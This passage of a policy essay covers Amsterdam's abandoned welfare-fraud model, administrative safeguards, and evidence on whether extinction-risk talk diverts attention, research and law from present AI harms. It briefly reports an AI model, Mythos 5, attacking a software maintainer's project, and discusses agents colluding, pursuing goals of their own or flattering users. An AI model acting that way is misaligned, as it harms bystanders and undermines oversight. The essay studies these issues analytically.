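Better information may help. Walter describes an experiment in which more people recognised a biased program after reading a simple explanation of it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions the tendency to rely on them too much (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*), but mentioning the tendency in a law doesn't remove it.

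Green's second criticism is that a weak supervisor can be worse than none, because having one leads people to accept a bad system and gives its makers somebody to blame. He wants agencies to explain in writing why they should use a program at all, with evidence that the planned supervision works, and to get public approval before they start. This would make the agency's decision to buy the software the main safeguard, rather than the official who supervises it.

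### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam came close to carrying out such a programme. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine. Officials wanted to avoid another childcare benefits scandal. They chose a model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality and age. They also consulted data protection officials and the firm Deloitte. They gave the model and its results to journalists, whose findings appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

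The city first ran the model on nearly a year of past applications, where its mistakes could not harm anyone. It looked fair by some measures and unfair by others.

| Measure (first version of the model) | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
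| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. No adjustment can remove every gap, because the data recorded real problems in about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones. Those records may reflect caseworkers' prejudices. The city chose the second measure so that needless investigations would fall evenly on both groups.

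It then changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made serious errors counted for less. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and afterwards the gap nearly vanished. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

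In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding the applications that deserved flagging. The bias had also reversed, so that women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €535,000.

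The excess of flags is an example of what AI safety researchers call distributional shift. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have corrected this by raising the score needed for a flag. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

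The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers. If so, the city had no direct way to tell whether the model did worse than caseworkers would have with those applicants.

Amsterdam's safeguards still mattered, because they stopped a doubtful system after 1,600 cases. OpenAI's update also passed its early tests and failed in use, but it had already reached all of ChatGPT's users. Most of Amsterdam's safeguards came from research on fairness, and the decision to stop was political. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, said other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased program.

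The remedies Amsterdam tried did not produce a fair way to screen welfare applications. The city went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had wanted the city to stop, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare and hadn't applied, a question the city would not have reached by testing for bias. Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination requires dealing with its deeper causes.

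### Older remedies

Public administration had its own safeguards long before anyone worried about AI, and most of them resemble something that AI developers now do.

| Safeguard in administration | Nearest equivalent for AI | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for each decision | Explanations, or reading a model's reasoning | The stated reasons mislead the reader |
| Appeal | Human review of an automated decision | The injured person has to start it |
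| Legal review | Tests before release | Managers ignore the result |
| A named responsible official | A safety lead in a team of agents | The person lacks the power to act |
| Protection for people who warn | Testers who can block a release | Good figures outweigh their doubts |

The evidence for the older safeguards comes mostly from experience rather than trials, and some of that experience is bad. Robodebt ran for years despite having both appeals and legal advice. Green points out that many people don't know they can ask for a review or can't afford to pursue one, and that it may come too late. The safeguards' one advantage over a better model is that they can still work when the people in charge want the wrong thing. For example, a court can overrule a minister whose instructions a perfectly obedient chatbot would carry out.

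*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tries to join the two traditions, drawing on the 2016 list of accident problems and on system safety. It argues that the most serious failure may be the gradual loss of people's ability to notice and correct errors. An office could adopt a program that makes fewer mistakes than its staff and still become more dangerous if nobody remained who could recognise the program's mistakes.

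They want to prevent "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer approves decisions without the time, evidence or authority to question them. They recommend a minimum time for each review, a named person responsible for the whole system, a threshold of failures at which the organisation must stop, and reports of near misses. They also suggest measuring how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch. This is useful because a low rate of overturned decisions could mean either that the program is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading. For example, reviewers who overturn 2% of decisions but miss nine out of ten planted errors have stopped reading.

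Planted errors are similar to the trip wires described by Amodei and colleagues, but they test the supervisor instead of the machine. Kasneci and Kasneci propose their measures in a perspective article without testing them, so we don't know how well the package would work. Some of the measures would also be easy to game. For example, a reviewer required to spend at least ten minutes on a file could open it and do something else until the time is up.

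### What AI developers borrow from institutions

Banks and government departments have long guarded against careless or dishonest staff by limiting what each person can access, keeping records and having one person approve what another proposes. These controls don't require knowing whether an employee is honest, which makes them attractive for AI systems whose motives nobody can determine.

Kasneci and Kasneci apply the same rule when they say a model may propose an action but separate software should authorise it. Some evidence for such controls comes from the teams of agents that placed group orders, where blocking a purchase until the agent had read its messages helped, but naming a lead agent hardly did.

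In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of AI agents with roles, monitoring, rewards and sanctions. They doubt that training can guarantee good behaviour, because a capable model may develop goals of its own and agents that behave well separately may learn to collude. Their "governance graph" sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how to record and review the evidence. They aim to make obeying the rules each agent's best option, even if obeying them isn't one of its goals.

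Penalties for AI models run into the difficulty with fines that Kolt found in applying the law of human agents to AI. If a model has developed a goal that its developers don't understand, they won't know which penalty would change its behavior. Restrictions on access don't have this weakness, because they work whatever the model's goal is, as long as it can't get around them. So the parts of institutional design that limit what an agent can do should transfer to AI more easily than the parts that change its goals.

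So far, AI safety researchers seem to have learned more from institutions than institutions have learned from them. The researchers took the theory of incomplete contracts, the study of diffused responsibility and the separation of duties from people who studied or ran organisations. They have given offices some useful distinctions and a better account of why a target can help before it does harm. But no office has adopted a remedy from them and shown that it reduces wrong decisions. Learning from human feedback has worked well for language models, but it becomes relevant to a benefits office only when the office uses such a model to advise claimants. The office then also has to worry about whether the model will tell people what they want to hear.

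## Effects on public attention, research and law

The literature on superintelligence gives benefits offices few remedies, and critics from Crawford and Calo to O'Sullivan think it also harms them by drawing the attention of voters, researchers and legislators away from existing problems. People asserted or denied this causal claim for years before anyone collected much data.

### Five headlines

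The best experimental evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

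Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who had just read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

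| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI could cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes were increases, the opposite of what distraction would cause. The seventh was the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect, so the two researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the rise of 0.18 was still clearly significant, but the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051).

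The fall didn't reappear in the third study, which was partly meant to check the second. Calculated from the published P value, the true effect on that rating in the third study was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The two studies' results differ by more than chance would usually produce. In the second study, half the participants were British and each participant rated only one present harm. In the third, all were American and rated several. Either difference might matter, so repeating the experiment in Britain would be worthwhile.

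Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make people forget about welfare software, but much weaker evidence about what happens to budgets and laws.

Someone rating risks can give both 8 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to divide them between the two. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. The experiment also measured opinion straight after a single exposure. By 2024 the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction, so if that coverage had already changed people's priorities, it would have changed the control group's too.

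In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly takes the experiments as evidence against the idea that long-term risks simply distract individuals from present ones. It leaves open how discussion of long-term risks affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

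### Searches, followers and grants

Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, looked for effects outside the laboratory after a sudden increase in warnings about AI. In the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. If worry about extinction takes attention from present harms, interest in those harms should have fallen soon afterwards.

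Grunewald used Google searches to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, allowing for overall interest in AI, which drives both. Searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell when interest in extinction rose. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose. He couldn't distinguish the other ten effects from zero. Copyright showed the largest fall, about 0.3 standard deviations, but most people who search for that word aren't thinking about AI.

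The method assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unlikely. He also found that prominent critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. But some of these critics were in the news for attacking talk of extinction, so new followers may have been interested in that dispute and not in the automated systems used in places like benefits offices.

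His funding figures are more persuasive, because a foundation that makes one grant has less left for another. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the wave of concern about extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

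These organisations evidently weren't short of money in 2023. However, foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so they may have started considering some of these before the spring. Grunewald's table also contains no grants to safety organisations. Funding for ethics could have tripled while funding for safety rose tenfold, and a critic could then reasonably say that safety had taken money that ethics would otherwise have received. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the effects of automated decisions, makes a similar claim in a position paper, writing that beliefs about superintelligence receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and its political allies. Checking this would require adding up what the same donors gave to each field every year, starting well before 2023.

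Grunewald's main policy example was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered present harms as well as the most powerful models. His best counterexample was the AI Safety Summit that Britain held the following month. Three of its four round-table discussions of risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that countries could handle bias and misinformation through their own laws and through international talks already under way. This reasoning is sensible for one summit but would be weak if organisers used it for every summit.

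Grunewald worked in AI governance and says he was closer to the safety side. He published his analysis in December 2023, less than seven months after the statement on extinction, which is a short time in lawmaking. But Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, has moved in the same direction. He said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, and that the two camps had often benefited from each other's policy efforts even though they seldom wanted to work together.

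By the end of his essay, Grunewald had come to think the distraction argument wasn't very important. Whether someone thinks time spent on extinction risk is wasted depends on whether they put the chance of extinction near zero or at, say, 10%. Data on searches and grants can't settle that disagreement, but they can show whether one cause grows at another's expense, which is enough to test the claim about attention.

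### What researchers write about

A research paper takes months of work, so papers are better evidence of priorities than ratings or searches are. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. They argue that safety research has come to dominate how people judge AI while leaving out harm to Black people.

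| Papers | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) | 4.1 times |

Safety research grew very fast and overtook ethics research in 2025, but the share of papers on ethics also rose. If safety had grown by taking researchers from ethics, that share should have fallen. At its 2020 share, ethics would have produced about 920 papers in 2025, roughly 290 fewer than it did. Research on race also grew faster than the conferences as a whole. Ethics might have grown even faster without competition for students and jobs, but a count of papers can't show that. A survey of doctoral students who considered both fields would be a better way to find out.

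Silva and Oduro's other main result is that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Much of this gap follows from their definitions. They told the model that ethics research is about harms AI causes to people and groups, and safety research is about misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They then decided that catastrophic risk alone wouldn't count as harm to people. A paper on preventing an AI-designed pandemic could therefore be counted as mentioning no harm to people.

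They acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the result, and they tried to get around this by recording the words each abstract used, whichever field it belonged to. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Researchers found that alignment training and toxic-language filters, both of which developers use to make models safer, could disadvantage speakers of African American English, but they published these findings as ethics. Dividing the subject into safety and ethics can therefore do harm even if neither half is shrinking, because a developer who reads only safety papers could easily miss a fault in a safety measure.

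Roytburg and Miller measured the division between the two camps. They started with 102,329 conference papers, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords such as "reward hacking" or "algorithmic bias", and had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, compared with about half if they had chosen collaborators at random.

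Roytburg and Miller class 51% of these authors as "mixed" because they had written papers that matched keywords from both lists. The percentages they report for the whole network, for safety researchers (73.5%) and for ethics researchers (68.2%) fit together exactly if there are only two groups, so the calculation seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a camp. The result shows that specialists mostly work with specialists of their own kind, but it is much weaker evidence about the half of the network that does some of both.

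Some of their other results are weaker evidence of a split than they suggest. They call the links between the camps fragile because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest routes from one camp to the other, but the figure was still 86% when they shuffled the labels at random. They also measured the share of author pairs who could reach each other in five steps, from co-author to co-author. For a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, it was 16.9%, which is lower than for two safety researchers (23.6%) but slightly higher than for two ethics researchers (15.0%).

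A lack of collaboration between two research groups doesn't show that one is diverting resources from the other. Heart surgeons and skin specialists, for example, seldom write papers together, but this isn't taken as a sign that either group is using up the other's funding.

The two studies also define safety research differently. For the 4,317 papers included in both, Silva and Oduro's first round of sorting agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. It put most of the remaining papers labeled safety under reliability or ordinary machine learning. Whether safety appears to be crowding out other work can therefore depend heavily on the definition used.

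Even under Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, very little of the research is about superintelligence. They list control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk as the subjects closest to catastrophe. Together these make up 28 of 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%. Almost three-quarters of the papers study what happens inside models, how to attack models to find their weaknesses, or how to train them to behave as intended. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from about 18% of safety papers in 2020 to under 1% in 2025, although the number of papers stayed at six or eight a year.

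This makes it hard to argue that conference researchers neglect benefits offices because they are busy imagining superintelligence. However, many people study the insides of models because they fear what later models might do, and their abstracts may not mention this. The count also covers only the main conference programmes, and a good deal of work on dangerous behaviour appears elsewhere, such as the British and company investigations of Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer.

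The data better support the complaint that safety researchers study models but seldom the places where people use them. About 94% of their papers rely on automatic measurements, 1% study people, and 0.8% draw on systems in use. Researchers could work this way without ever thinking about superintelligence, because a model is easier to experiment on than an office.

Ethics researchers do better than safety researchers, but by less than the distraction argument would suggest. Fewer than 5% of ethics papers draw on systems in use. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 25 (0.6%) were mainly about public bodies' use of AI, and 70 were mainly about ways to contest decisions. Scholars of law and public administration publish elsewhere, so the true amount of research is larger. But at these conferences, both safety and ethics researchers neglected subjects such as benefits offices. If every safety researcher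 had moved to ethics and chosen subjects in the same proportions as ethics researchers, about 13 of the 2,182 safety papers would have been about public bodies' use of AI.

### The European Union's AI Act

Laws offer a stricter test, because a legislature can postpone one rule and enforce another. The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for "high-risk" uses of AI. According to European Commission guidance, the high-risk uses include AI that determines whether authorities grant, refuse or reduce benefits, or reclaim them, which is what ruined the Dutch parents.

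Something like the pattern critics fear did occur. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as planned. The duties for high-risk uses such as welfare were due a year later, but in the summer of 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay also covers software that sorts job applications, marks exams or assesses loans, as Euronews (2025) reported when the Commission proposed it. Some welfare claimants will wait longer for the protection these duties provide, because public authorities that already use high-risk systems have until August 2030 to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including public authority compliance deadline for legacy high-risk AI systems*.

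The order in which the rules arrived doesn't suggest that one set replaced the other. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 already covered high-risk uses, and legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models later without removing them. The reasons for the delay are also fairly ordinary. To comply with the high-risk rules, companies need technical standards, which the European Commission describes as voluntary but decisive, since they help companies know what to do and authorities know what to check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the history:

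- In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver by April 2025.
- They missed that deadline, and then an extended one in August 2025.
- The first standard came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules should have applied.

The Omnibus cites the missing standards as one reason for postponement. The rules for general-purpose models could go ahead because they didn't depend on standards. The Commission hasn't requested any for these models and refers companies to a code of practice instead.

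Economic pressure also played a part. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that officials presented the changes as a way to simplify the rules, lighten burdens and protect Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for consumers' interests in financial regulation, opposes the delay. He told Euronews that it amounted to a strategy of "deregulate to accelerate", and that people could be refused loans because of a biased model. Though they disagree on much else, both see an economic motive, and neither blames fear of superintelligence.

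The Omnibus retreated on some present harms but strengthened protections against others. Orrick reports that it banned additional uses of AI and gave companies more legal room to process personal data when checking for bias. It also gave the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the Act, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

The standards might have been ready if officials had spent less time on general-purpose models, as someone who believes in diversion could argue. Records of how many staff worked on each set of rules would help to settle this. Without them, late standards and worries about growth explain the delay well enough.

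### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain is a better example for the critics. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

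The technology secretary defended the change in two ways. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary committee on science that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on. Sunak's description of the institute makes the second defence hard to accept, at least as an account of what the government had promised.

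The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to address such harms. The Fairness Innovation Challenge helps people who want to build fairer systems, but it isn't a body of experts that can examine a department's software and report whether it discriminates.

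The institute, a public body, dropped a present harm from its remit but kept its interest in loss of control, a subject that came out of the literature on superintelligence. Kyle's letter cites a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks may come from "the models themselves", and in 2026 the institute did some of the best research on why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project.

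But the government's announcement mostly emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse, rather than superintelligence. Criminals already use AI to commit fraud and make such images, so these are present harms as much as bias is. The institute's new team for criminal misuse was to work with the Home Office. The change therefore favoured harms caused by criminals and hostile states over harms caused by employers and government departments, rather than future harms over present ones.

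Another explanation is political. The announcement came a few weeks after President Trump took office, and in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. It included a new agreement with Anthropic and a promise of economic growth. A government that wanted to please Washington and the AI industry would have had reasons to avoid the subject of bias even if nobody had written about superintelligence. It would also have had reasons to drop the word "safety", which it would have been unlikely to do if safety researchers had captured its attention.

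Comparing the institute's spending before and after February 2025 would show how much the announcement changed. If the institute had hardly any staff working on bias before then, the government mostly gave up a promise to do that work, rather than work already under way. That would still matter to someone harmed by a biased program, but it would mean that the money had gone elsewhere from the start.

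### Lobbying and changes of government

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending both its civil rights provisions, which addressed present harms, and its reporting duties for the largest models, which addressed advanced AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) attributed the direction of American policy at that time to the technology lobby and the administration's own views, and predicted that laws would favour faster development unless large numbers of people objected. The lobby was copying the cryptocurrency industry by setting up super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI.

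This suggests a way to tell lobbying from diversion. If fear of superintelligence diverts legislators, rules on advanced AI should gain while rules on present harms lose. If companies are resisting regulation in general, both should lose. The American case of January 2025 fits the second pattern. The European and British cases look more like the first, because work on powerful models went ahead while protections for ordinary people were postponed or dropped. In their documents, however, Brussels and London attribute those decisions to standards, growth, crime and national security.

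O'Sullivan, who thinks companies use talk of superintelligence to deflect regulation, would object to treating lobbying and diversion as alternatives. If he is right, we would expect lobbyists who wanted the European delay to have told officials that welfare and hiring software was a minor matter compared with the dangers of advanced AI. According to HackerNoon, which cites Reuters, the companies argued that they couldn't comply without clearer standards and guidance. A company might make the same sort of argument about rules on cookie notices or car exhausts. Officials' notes of their meetings with companies would show whether anyone also brought up superintelligence.
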